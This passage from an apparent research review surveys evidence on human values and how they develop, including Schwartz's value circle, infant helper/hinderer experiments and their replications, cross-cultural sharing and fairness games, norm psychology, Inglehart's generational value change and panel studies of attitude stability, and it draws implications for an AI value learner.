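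Suppose a translator makes the portrait of an obedient person sound slightly more flattering in the village's language than in the city's. Villagers and city people who care equally about obedience will then rate the portrait differently, with villagers perhaps giving it a 5 and city people a 4. This is a difference in *τ*, but a value learner that took the scores at face value would treat it as a difference in values. Centring does not help, because it removes a person's general tendency to give high ratings but not a bias in one portrait.

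Because these data failed the scalar test, they can't show whether people in one country care more about tradition than people in another. This is a common problem with Schwartz's questionnaires. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers using the short version in the European Social Survey could separate only seven values, and those also passed the metric test but not the scalar one. Results have been better for smaller sets of similar countries. Ten of the nineteen values reached full or partial scalar invariance across most of the eight Westernised countries studied.

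### A widely shared ranking

Countries rank values more similarly than Schwartz's theory of their structure requires. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average value priorities across 62 countries. In most of them, people ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest.

Scores were similar across the 49 groups. The median centred score was 0.79 for caring about people close to oneself and −1.40 for power over other people. The 75th-percentile score for power was lower than the 25th-percentile score for any other value. Scores for tradition varied most, with the middle half of the groups between −0.94 and −0.33.

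Schwartz and Bardi argue that the ranking is shared because every society depends on cooperation, so parents and leaders everywhere encourage people to value each other's welfare and discourage the pursuit of power. This is plausible, but the questionnaire's wording may also contribute. Few people in any country will happily say that they resemble someone who wants others to do as she says, however they behave at work or at home. A questionnaire also cannot settle how far people act on the shared ranking.

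### Children's values

Children under about ten find the written portraits too hard, so Anna Döring and her colleagues made a picture survey. Two captioned pictures stand for each of the ten values, and the child sorts all twenty by importance. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* (Döring, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) covered 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Poland, Bulgaria, Italy, New Zealand and the United States. In every country the four groups of values occupied separate regions of the map, arranged much as in adults.

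In five of the countries, children also ranked self-transcendence highest and self-enhancement lowest. In New Zealand, openness ranked slightly above self-transcendence, but only 83 children took part there. Age made little difference. Older children gave slightly more weight to openness (a correlation of 0.17) and slightly less to conservation (−0.15).

The program that drew the maps started from the positions predicted by the theory, which favored a circular result. Still, the maps fit the data better than maps of random numbers would. Another limitation, which Döring and colleagues acknowledge, is that none of the six societies is strongly traditional and hierarchical. *Assessment of children's value structures and value preferences* extends the evidence to France, Portugal and Chile, and reports differentiated structures with both the pictures and the written portraits.

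Data from a whole group can form a circle even if some children in the group do not have a coherent set of values. In a coherent set, neighbouring values are about equally important to the child, and opposite values differ in importance. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch (2022), in *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, measured how far each of 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 in twelve countries departed from this pattern. Coherence was highest at ages 9 and 10 and lower at younger and older ages. They found the same rise and fall when they tested 629 Polish children three times, a year apart.

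This is an odd developmental pattern in the value structure itself. Children may reconsider their values as adolescence begins, or twelve-year-olds may sort the pictures less carefully because the task bores them. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, found that older samples fitted the circle better than younger ones, which suggests that the fall in fit is temporary. However, their adolescents filled in the written questionnaire instead of sorting pictures, so the change of instrument may explain some of the improvement.

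That study combined thirteen longitudinal samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 children and adolescents, and its main finding was that those whose values were less coherent at the start changed more later on. The pooled correlations were between 0.15 and 0.20 when Daniel and colleagues compared each child with the theoretical circle, and between 0.29 and 0.40 when they compared the child with the structure found in that child's own sample. This may be because children find conflicting values uncomfortable and adjust them until they fit together. But careless answers would produce a similar correlation, because a child who answers at random will look incoherent the first time and will seem to have changed by the second.

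Children's priorities also vary with their upbringing by this age. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam gave the picture survey to 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins and found that value priorities were linked to gender and religiosity in the familiar ways. Both the common structure and the differences between families are visible by age seven, and it is not clear whether either comes first.

### From adolescence into adulthood

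In Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues' *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, 382 pupils answered the written questionnaire six times over two years, starting at age ten. On average, self-enhancement and openness became more important to them. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues' *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, from 15 to 18.

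Rank-order stability among these older students was moderate at best. Vecchione and colleagues report correlations over three years of between 0.30, for independence of action, and 0.56, for following rules. Squaring the 0.30 shows that students' scores for independence of action at one time predict 9% of the differences between them at the other. A value learner would therefore be unwise to rely on what someone wrote at 15 about wanting to make their own decisions.

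The order of values within each student looked more stable, with an average correlation of 0.66. Part of that correlation comes from a ranking nearly everyone shares, since most people put benevolence above power at both 15 and 18. With the average profile removed, the correlation fell to 0.45.

People's value rankings become more consistent in early adulthood. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed young adults for eight years. For three-quarters of them, the correlation between their own earlier and later rankings was above 0.45 in the first part of the study and above 0.61 in the second. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important on average, achievement became less important, and openness stayed about the same.

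The changes in individual young adults followed the circle, even though power and self-transcendence, which are opposites on it, both went up on average. The high-school students' averages for power over others and care for nature also rose together. Opposite values can both rise on average while individual changes follow the circle if, for example, nearly everyone comes to care more about both power and other people's welfare, but those who gain most on one gain least on the other. The circle can therefore help to predict how one person's values will change together, but it does not determine which values will become more important to people as they grow up.

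*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses long-term surveys of Germans who were on average 21 in 1990 and in their mid to late forties by 2016. The correlation between one survey and the next rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for conservation and from 0.55 to 0.65 for openness, after a dip in between. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, whereas strong personality traits were no more stable than weak ones. An AI that has an old profile of someone can therefore rely more on the values that person ranked highest than on the rest.

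The direction of change in later life is less certain. In the European Social Survey, older people typically put more weight on conservation, and less on openness and self-enhancement, than younger people do. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which used different scales, found a compatible trend over three years, as participants became less materialistic and self-interested and more collectivist. But older and younger people also grew up in different times, and few studies run long enough to separate the effects of age and generation. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* covers three years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* is better suited to the question because it covers twelve years and compares four generations, though twelve years is still a small part of an adult life.

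### Is the circle in people or in the questionnaire?

One reason for suspicion is that centring produces negative correlations by itself. A person's centred scores always add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to be offset by lower scores elsewhere. With *k* values whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between any two of them must be

$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.33 for four. Some conflict between values would therefore appear in the data even if people felt none. The picture survey has the same effect, because a child who puts one picture at the top has to put another lower down. But centring cannot explain why the strongest negative correlations keep appearing between the same values. If it were the only cause, power would conflict with achievement as much as with benevolence.

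*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky first found the circle using someone else's questionnaire, a survey that the psychologist Milton Rokeach had developed in the 1970s, in which people rank two lists of 18 values. Researchers have since found similar structures with portraits, pictures and animations.

How clearly the circle appears depends on the instrument. An earlier analysis of 53 samples of teachers, who filled in Schwartz's older survey, found an average similarity of only 0.53 between each sample's map of ten values and the overall map. With the new questionnaire, the average is 0.95. Schwartz and Cieciuch take this as evidence that the new questionnaire is better, and it probably is. But researchers also revised it several times, knowing which pattern they hoped to see.

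A related objection is that the circle reflects similarities in what words mean. People who say they like adventure also say they like excitement, but this may have more to do with the two words than with the people. In the 49 groups, answers to two of the three portraits for wealth and resources, about being rich and having the power money brings, were more alike than the theory allowed for. Schwartz and Cieciuch attribute this to the portraits' similar meaning, which gives the objection some support.

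Similar meanings could explain why neighbouring values go together, but they explain less about the opposites. "Helpful" and "powerful" are not antonyms, and a person could easily want to be both. In an experiment that Döring and colleagues describe, the psychologist Gregory Maio and his colleagues had participants think about self-transcendence values. The participants then rated those values as more important and power and achievement as less important, while the values in between did not change. They also became more helpful. If the result holds up, the conflict affects behaviour as well as language. But experiments that try to change behaviour with a brief reminder have often failed when other researchers repeated them.

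### Who is missing, and what the structure leaves open

None of the 49 groups is a small-scale society like Kokwet, the Kenyan community that Harkness and colleagues studied. Most are national samples that local researchers recruited as best they could, and in 29 of them the average age was under 30. The only two African groups, from Ghana and South Africa, answered in English. Even among these groups, the circle was less clear in poorer countries, so it would be rash to assume it holds among herders or foragers who have never filled in a form. Attempts to validate the theory in China have also given inconsistent results, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*.

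Where the circle holds, it could make a value learner's task easier. If a person's values follow a smooth wave around the circle, the learner can approximate all ten centred scores from only two numbers, the position of the wave's peak and its height.

The circle does not show which values a person rates highest. The village woman and the city man from the example both have coherent values, since each rates two neighbouring groups high and the two opposite groups low. They agree about self-transcendence and self-enhancement but give opposite ratings to conservation and openness. The ranking that most countries share would not resolve that disagreement either, because tradition ranks low on average but its ratings vary more than those of any other value.

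Even a correct score leaves out details that an AI would need. In Döring and colleagues' survey, one of the pictures for tradition shows a scene in a church. For the Bulgarian children, the researchers replaced it with an Orthodox church. Two children from different churches who give that picture the same rank care equally about tradition, but different changes to the Sunday service would upset them. To respect their values, an AI would have to know which church each child attends.

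## Infants' choices and children's sharing in different societies

Schwartz's questionnaires record what people say is important. Other psychologists have observed children's behaviour instead, by offering babies a choice of puppets and asking older children to divide food or tokens. The puppet experiments test whether babies have a moral preference before culture has had much time to influence them. The sharing experiments show when children in different societies begin to behave differently, and whether they come to resemble the adults around them.

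### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence for an inborn moral preference comes from a puppet show in Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies aged 6 and 10 months watched a climber, a wooden shape with eyes, try and fail to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up from below, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. Once the babies had watched often enough to lose interest, an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer and noted which one each baby reached for. All twelve of the younger babies chose the helper, as did fourteen of the sixteen older ones.

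To test whether the babies liked the helper or merely disliked the hinderer, the researchers also offered a neutral character that had neither helped nor hindered. Babies preferred the helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that babies judge individuals by how they treat others. They added that such an early ability supports the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. This second claim is weaker than the first, because people have already fed and comforted a six-month-old hundreds of times, giving the baby many chances to learn that helpers are useful.

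*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposed a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, and babies may just have liked the character they had seen with the bouncing. When the climber instead bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber in the new version did not look steadily uphill, so babies may not have realised it wanted to get there. In her experiments, babies' preference for the helper depended on the climber's gaze and not on the bouncing.

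Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a version in which a puppet tries to open a box with a toy inside. In the original, 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither repetition confirmed the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of the 32 babies reached for the helper.

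Small studies can miss a real effect, so infant researchers organised a much larger test through ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the result in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, of whom 567 provided usable data. The researchers showed some babies the climber and others the same movements with a lifeless object in its place, to check whether babies simply like things that push upwards. With the climber, 49% of babies chose the helper, and with the object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

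If about half of the 567 babies saw the climber, the margin of error is around six percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a slight preference, but not with anything close to the 93% in the original sample. The laboratories excluded nearly half their babies, for reasons that may include fussing or refusing to choose, and those babies may have differed from the rest. Even so, the hill experiment no longer supports the claim that people are born preferring those who help.

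Babies may be able to tell helpers from hinderers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene with a ball, in which earlier studies may have found larger effects, and measured where babies looked instead of what they grabbed. The 11-month-olds looked more at the helper, but the results were mixed when characters behaved inconsistently. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, as the paper suggests, but it is also harder to interpret, since people look at things for many reasons besides liking them. Even if babies do like helpers and want them nearby, they may not be willing to help anyone themselves.

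### Sharing when it costs something

Older children can show that willingness by giving something away. In the dictator game, a player receives some items and decides how many, if any, to give to another person, who has no say. As *Young dictators* explains, researchers run the game only once and usually keep the players anonymous, so that the giver cannot expect a favour in return. For small children, they often simplify it to a choice between two fixed ways of dividing the items.

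House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, took a game of this kind to six societies, where 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults played it:

| Society | Main livelihood | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, United States | Urban work | 75 | 28 |
| Yasawa Island, Fiji | Gardening and sea foraging | 75 | 25 |
| Aka, Central African Republic | Hunting and gathering | 35 | 10 |
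| Himba, Namibia | Herding and gardening | 82 | 32 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | Gardening | 37 | 25 |
| Martu, Australia | Hunting and gathering | 22 | none |

Each child sat opposite another child they knew, with two trays of food between them. In one game, the child chose between a tray with two pieces for themselves and none for the other child, and a tray with one piece for each. In the other game, the child got one piece either way and decided only whether the other child got one too. Each child also played both games with nobody sitting opposite, because some children might pick an evenly split tray for reasons other than generosity.

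In the costly game, children chose the even tray 34% of the time when another child was there and 22% of the time when nobody was, so only the 12-point difference is good evidence of generosity. In the free game, the figures were 60% and 51%.

The two games differed more clearly in how behaviour changed with age. When sharing didn't require giving anything up, children everywhere shared more as they grew older, with little difference between societies. When it did, sharing became rarer in all six societies as children approached middle childhood, which begins at about six. After that, sharing increased a lot with age in some societies and only a little in others, in each case moving towards the level of the local adults.

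House and colleagues checked this by comparing four statistical models, with a penalty for complexity. For the free game, the model with one age pattern for all societies had a 94% probability of being the best of the four. For the costly game, the best of the four was almost certainly the model in which each society had its own pattern. Confusion is unlikely to explain the divergence, because children reliably chose two pieces each over one piece each from about age five, well before the societies diverged.

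The curves for individual societies are less certain than the overall pattern. The 22 Martu children, for example, were spread over many years of age, so there were only a few at each age. Because of this, the models pull each society's estimates towards the average across all societies. This reduces the risk of exaggerating differences, but the exact curves for Martu and Aka children remain rather uncertain.

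Children's sharing may also differ between societies at a younger age than this experiment suggests. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an older study in which 3- and 5-year-olds from seven cultures divided six or seven food items between themselves and an experimenter. In four of the cultures, the most common response was to keep everything. Self-interest declined with age in several cultures but not all. When the items were more valuable, children in all but one culture were overwhelmingly selfish at both ages.

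### Refusing an unequal share

A child who dislikes unfairness may also turn down an unfair offer, and the inequity game tests this. An experimenter sets out sweets for each of two children, and one child decides whether to accept them for both. If that child accepts, both get their sweets; otherwise, neither gets any.

Disadvantageous inequity aversion means refusing a split because the other person would get more, while advantageous inequity aversion means refusing it because one would get more oneself. Adults show the first strongly and the second weakly, according to *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality*. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013) notes that research on children had also found an asymmetry.

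Peter Blake and colleagues ran this game with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States, and published the results in 2015 as *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries were refusing to get less than their partner. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to refuse getting more than their partner, and they did so later.

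Refusing the smaller share, which children did in every society studied, is more ambiguous than refusing the larger one. If the child deciding is offered one sweet and the partner four, the child may refuse, leaving both with nothing, out of a belief in equality or simply a dislike of getting less. If the child is offered four and the partner one, a child who refuses gives up more than the partner loses, so the refusal is better evidence of concern for fairness. Children refused the larger share in only three of the societies. Uganda was one of them, which makes it hard to treat the difference as one between the West and everyone else.

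In both House's and Blake's experiments, children differ most between societies when fairness requires them to give up an advantage, and the differences become visible in middle childhood or later. A more recent paper, *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), finds that these differences begin between about ages 7 and 10 in both kinds of game.

### A readiness to follow local norms

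Young children seem to know that they should share even when they keep the food. In an American experiment that House and colleagues discuss, children of three and four said that they and others ought to divide things equally, but children did not do so until they were seven or eight. Between those ages, they may become more willing to give something up to follow a norm they already know.

This idea belongs to a theory called norm psychology. House's group, following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, defines a social norm as a rule people follow because they believe that enough people in their community follow it and that enough people expect them to. The theory holds that people everywhere develop a readiness to learn and obey such rules, while their community supplies most of the content. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) notes that most societies have norms against assault and in favour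 of sharing, but differ widely in how much help they expect and from whom. This shared readiness to learn local norms could therefore make children in different places less alike as they grow up.

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested the theory with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. They worked in Berlin, Phoenix, Pune in India and La Plata in Argentina, on the Pacific island of Tanna, and among the Shuar of Ecuador, the Wichí of Argentina and the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. Participants again chose whether to keep two rewards or keep one and give one away. This time the recipient was an absent, anonymous person, represented by a small wooden figure.

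Before choosing, each participant watched a video of a local adult thinking aloud about the two options. In the generous version, the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong. In the selfish version, the adult said the opposite, and in the neutral version, the adult said both were fine. The adult never made a choice, so participants had no behaviour to copy.

Adults watched only the neutral video before they chose. In Phoenix 54% shared, compared with 20% among the Shuar and 20% among the Hadza. In every society except the Hadza, the researchers then played both other videos and asked which was more correct. Adults were more likely to have shared if they preferred the generous message. They were also more likely to have shared if other people in their society preferred it, regardless of their own view, as one would expect if social norms matter as well as personal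 convictions.

This part of the test has two weaknesses. Adults gave their opinion after making their choice, so some may have picked the message that excused what they had just done. The comparison also covers only seven societies.

For children who had seen the neutral video, House and colleagues asked whether local adults' behaviour predicted the children's choices better as the children got older. In simplified form, their model was

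$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bA + ct + d\,(A \times t)$$

where *p* is the probability that a child shares, *A* is how readily adults in that society share, and *t* is the child's age. The important number is *d*. If it is positive, children's choices follow those of local adults more closely with age. House and colleagues estimated it at 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.16. In the fitted model, children began to resemble local adults after about age 8, and the resemblance became statistically reliable after about age 10.

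Older children in Pune and on Tanna were exceptions, sharing less than the adults did. Adults in both places were split almost evenly over what to do and over which message was correct, so children may have had no clear norm to learn. The Berlin children did not clearly come to share as adults did either, but the oldest in this part of the study were only about ten.

The most direct test of the mechanism used six of the societies, leaving out Tanna and the Hadza. The researchers randomly assigned children to one of the three videos. The effects were large, given that each video showed only an adult saying a few sentences. Compared with the neutral video, the generous one multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish one cut them to a little over a third. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have had a chance of about 65% after the generous video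 and 13% after the selfish one.

A model in which children in all six societies responded to the videos in the same way also predicted the data better than one that allowed the societies to differ. But the response was already reliable at age 4 in Berlin and Phoenix, while it became reliable at around 6 to 8 in La Plata and Pune and among the Shuar and Wichí.

The evidence that children become more responsive as they grow up is much weaker. The effect of the generous video increased with age, but the interval for that increase started at exactly zero, and the effect of the selfish video showed no reliable change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children in very different places will follow a new norm even when it means giving something up. It is weaker evidence that growing responsiveness causes societies to diverge, because self-control and the ability to see another person's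 perspective also improve in middle childhood.

The results from Berlin and Phoenix raise another problem for the theory. Young children there followed the video's recommendation, but without one they did not behave much like local adults. House and colleagues suggest that the children took the message to mean "this is what adults want". If so, they were obeying an authority and not yet following a community's rule, a distinction that Turiel's work suggests even young children can make.

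Researchers also disagree about where the readiness comes from. Many norm psychologists think that natural selection produced mental mechanisms specifically for handling norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues instead that people inherit general learning processes, and that children learn to think explicitly about rules by interacting with other people. The video experiment cannot show which view is right, because adults in all six societies correct children and talk to them about right and wrong. The difference may not matter much for a value learner, provided that every community it meets raises children in a similar way.

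*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes an experiment in which German children aged 6 to 9 shared more often when told they could share as they thought they should than when told they could share as they wished. According to *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children can infer the norms of an unfamiliar setting from brief exposure and change their behaviour to match.

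### Sharing outside the game

It is uncertain how well any of these choices predict what children do at home. House's 2013 paper notes that people in all six societies it covers cooperate a great deal in daily life, and that behaviour in the game may not be enough to predict this cooperation. For example, a Himba child who keeps two pieces of food when a researcher is watching may still share her meals with her cousins.

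How much children share also depends on the procedure. In the 2013 study, the youngest children shared more than those a few years older. When House and colleagues later had children play alone for an anonymous recipient, that early generosity did not appear. They suspect that small children need to see the other child before they feel any empathy or wish to please. In *Young dictators*, British and Indian children aged seven and eight gave less after talking about themselves. *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* found that even adults' refusals in the inequity game depend partly on which reward is offered.

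The experiments were also cross-sectional, meaning they compared different children at each age. If a village opened its first school four years ago, its 7-year-olds and 13-year-olds have had different childhoods, and the younger group may never come to behave like the older one. The evidence that children move towards local adult norms is therefore weaker than the longitudinal evidence for Kohlberg's lower stages.

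A single sample may also represent its society poorly. *Neighborhood Deprivation Negatively Impacts Children's Prosocial Behavior* cites a study of adults in Newcastle, England, where people in a very deprived neighbourhood gave far less in the dictator game than people in a more affluent one. The gap was roughly ten times the largest differences earlier research had found between cultures. Researchers recruiting in only one of these neighbourhoods would have reached quite different conclusions about English norms depending on which one they chose. Kinship, danger and livelihood may all be relevant to why norms differ between places.

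A harder problem for value learning is that sharing in these games may not express a value at all. Hadza foragers often move between camps, and researchers have found that each person's contribution to a common pot matches those of others in the same camp. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment* adds that the camps continue to differ even though their members keep changing. Adults who share more in a generous camp than in a stingy one may be adapting to the people around them, in which case their sharing is closer to a preference than to a value.

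Other evidence suggests that experiences in middle childhood can have more lasting effects. House and colleagues cite research in which children who lived through civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 became markedly more egalitarian in costly sharing tasks, an effect that seems to last into adulthood. Children who were 3 to 6 during the war did not change in this way. Some of what children learn in middle childhood may therefore stay with them, but a value learner could not tell from a single game how much.

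An AI could still use this regularity. To predict whether a 12-year-old in an unfamiliar community will give up something of their own to share with others, it could ask local adults what they consider correct and give their answers considerable weight, though it should give them much less weight for a 5-year-old. It would need new evidence from each community. Children's readiness to follow norms also depends fairly little on what the norms are. Children who heard an adult call sharing wrong shared less, and a machine with the same readiness could be taught to do the same.

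## Formative years and value change between generations

In the sharing experiments, older children behaved more like the adults around them. But values also change, whereas perfect copying would give each generation the same values as the last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question.

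Support for the law fell either because many adults changed their minds or because supporters died and younger people with other views took their place. In the second case, an AI that learns human values could still rely on an old profile of a person, but not on an old survey of a country.

### Scarcity and upbringing

The best-known theory of value change relies mainly on the second explanation. In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from surveys in six countries that the new conditions in which people grew up were changing the priorities of whole generations. His *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) presents the theory as two hypotheses.

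The scarcity hypothesis is that people prioritise their most pressing needs. When survival is uncertain, they put economic and physical security first, which Inglehart calls materialist values. When they can take survival for granted, they care more about self-expression, belonging and quality of life, which he calls post-materialist values. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in and change relatively little in adulthood.

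Together, the hypotheses describe a reaction norm with a long delay. A grandmother in the invented city who went hungry as a girl might still put security first at seventy, even though she now has plenty to eat. Her granddaughter, who has never missed a meal, would be more likely to put free expression first. Inglehart adds that values respond to how secure people feel, which depends on the welfare state as well as income.

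If he is right, a society's values change mainly as cohorts, groups of people born in the same period, replace one another. The yearly change in the percentage of adults who endorse a value is then

$$\Delta V = r\,(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}})$$

where *r* is the share of adults replaced each year, *V*<sub>new</sub> is the percentage of new adults who endorse the value, and *V*<sub>old</sub> is the percentage among those they replace. Suppose 2% of adults are replaced each year, and 60% of the new ones endorse free expression, compared with 20% of those who die. The total rises by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points a year. After ten years it has risen by 8 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

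The theory also predicts a delay of 15 or 20 years between the start of an economic boom and its effect on the electorate, because the children who grow up in the boom have to reach adulthood first. The electorate's values should stop changing once new adults hold the same values as the people they replace.

### Thirty-five years in Western Europe

Inglehart surveyed people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands about which goals they thought most important. The materialist options included fighting rising prices and maintaining order, while the post-materialist ones included free speech and more say in government decisions. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those under about 25, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

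One survey could not show whether the young would keep these priorities or become materialist as they aged. Inglehart therefore followed each cohort to 2006, using new samples of people born in the same years. High inflation temporarily pushed every cohort towards materialism, but most cohorts ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous.

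The trend between generations had stopped by then. Europeans born after 1965 were, if anything, slightly less post-materialist than those born in the two decades before. Inglehart attributes this to high youth unemployment, welfare cuts and stagnant incomes for most people, which had kept economic security from rising further. This explanation fits the theory, but he offered it after seeing the result.

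### Why age, period and cohort are hard to separate

Inglehart concludes that his analysis "shows no evidence whatever of life-cycle effects", meaning that aging did not make people more materialist. The data cannot establish this without a further assumption. A person's answer may depend on their age, the survey year (a period effect) and their birth year (a cohort effect). Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so two people cannot differ in only one of the three.

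In the simplest model, each has a straight-line effect:

$$V = a \cdot \text{age} + p \cdot \text{year} + c \cdot \text{birth year}$$

Adding any number to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose a survey finds that each cohort's post-materialism score stays level for decades, and that people score one point higher for each year later they were born. Two explanations fit equally well:

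| | Effect of each year of age | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of each later birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing matters | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Upbringing does not matter | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the second row, people lose a point a year as they age and gain one as society changes, so their scores stay level. Older people are more materialist only because they are old. Interviewing more people or continuing the survey for another century would not show which row is correct.

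The problem affects straight-line trends, but not every pattern. If all cohorts become more materialist in one year of high inflation and then recover, neither ageing nor birth year can easily explain the temporary change. To explain the long-term trend, however, researchers have to assume something that the survey data cannot test. Inglehart has to assume that the effects of ageing and of historical events did not cancel each other out for 35 years. That is reasonable, but older people also put more weight on conservation in Schwartz's questionnaires, so an effect of ageing is plausible.

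### Does hardship in youth leave a mark?

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security while people were growing up had no significant effect on their post-materialism later in life. Only economic conditions at the time of the interview had an effect, and education explained why younger cohorts scored higher. This is a serious objection to Inglehart's mechanism, though secure societies tend to keep children in school longer, which makes it hard to separate the effects of schooling and security.

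Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, accepts that generations differ but disputes that adults' values stay much the same. He used European surveys up to 1999 to compare the actual trend in post-materialism with what would have happened if no cohort had replaced another. Post-materialism also rose within cohorts, which he links to growing prosperity. He thinks early experiences matter but people keep learning throughout life, probably at a declining rate. This is compatible with Inglehart's own figures, in which most cohorts became slightly more post-materialist.

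Part of the disagreement may come from the index. A woman who wants the government to prioritise fighting rising prices during high inflation, but chooses free speech five years later, may have the same values but face a different problem. The index may therefore measure preferences between policies as much as values. Tormos cites critics who deny that post-materialism is a fundamental value, although he uses the index to test the socialisation hypothesis.

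### Do adults make lasting changes?

Inglehart's surveys interviewed different people each time. Panel surveys return to the same people, so they can show who changed and whether the change lasted. Kiley and Vaisey used panels from the General Social Survey to compare two models of how people answer:

$$\text{Active updating:}\quad y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}$$

$$\text{Settled dispositions:}\quad y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}$$

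Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is person *i*'s answer at time *t*, *ν* is whatever influences the person at that time, and *U*<sub>i</sub> is a fixed personal baseline. In the updating model, each new influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. In the settled model, the influence's effect disappears and the person returns to the baseline.

Imagine that a man rates the importance of obedience at 2 in one survey and 4 in the next. If he has updated his view, the best guess for the third survey is 4. If his disposition is settled, the best guess is 3, because both earlier answers are equally good evidence of his baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two possibilities in one equation:

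$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta y_{i1}$$

The number *φ* is the relative weight of the second answer. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important. The number *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and *α* is a constant.

They applied the equation to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The data came from three panels of adults between 2006 and 2014, each surveyed three times over four years. For 75 questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of updating. For most questions, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6.

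For example, 2,259 people said in three surveys whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second surveys, 257 changed their answer. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given their new answer again in the third. In fact, 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey treat those 18 as the evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because the expected half would also include people who had really changed. If they all kept their new view and everyone else was equally likely to give either answer, there would have been about 37 of them, still under 2% of the sample.

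Views on gay rights were an important exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed updating, during a period when political leaders were changing their own positions. Changes in party affiliation and churchgoing also tended to last, perhaps because other people help to keep them going. Some views, including ideology, showed lasting change only among people aged 30 or under. Answers about whether children should obey or think for themselves also showed some updating, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may change people's minds about this.

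The method can miss lasting changes. Random errors in people's answers look like temporary changes, so they push *φ* towards 0.5. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the change shows up in *α*, not *φ*. Kiley and Vaisey attribute growing support for legal marijuana mainly to cohort replacement, but *φ* could also be low if everyone's opinion had shifted by a similar amount.

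Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a method that also allowed the average to change. They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model was better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model was better in every panel for only three questions, none of which measures a value. These asked whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home.

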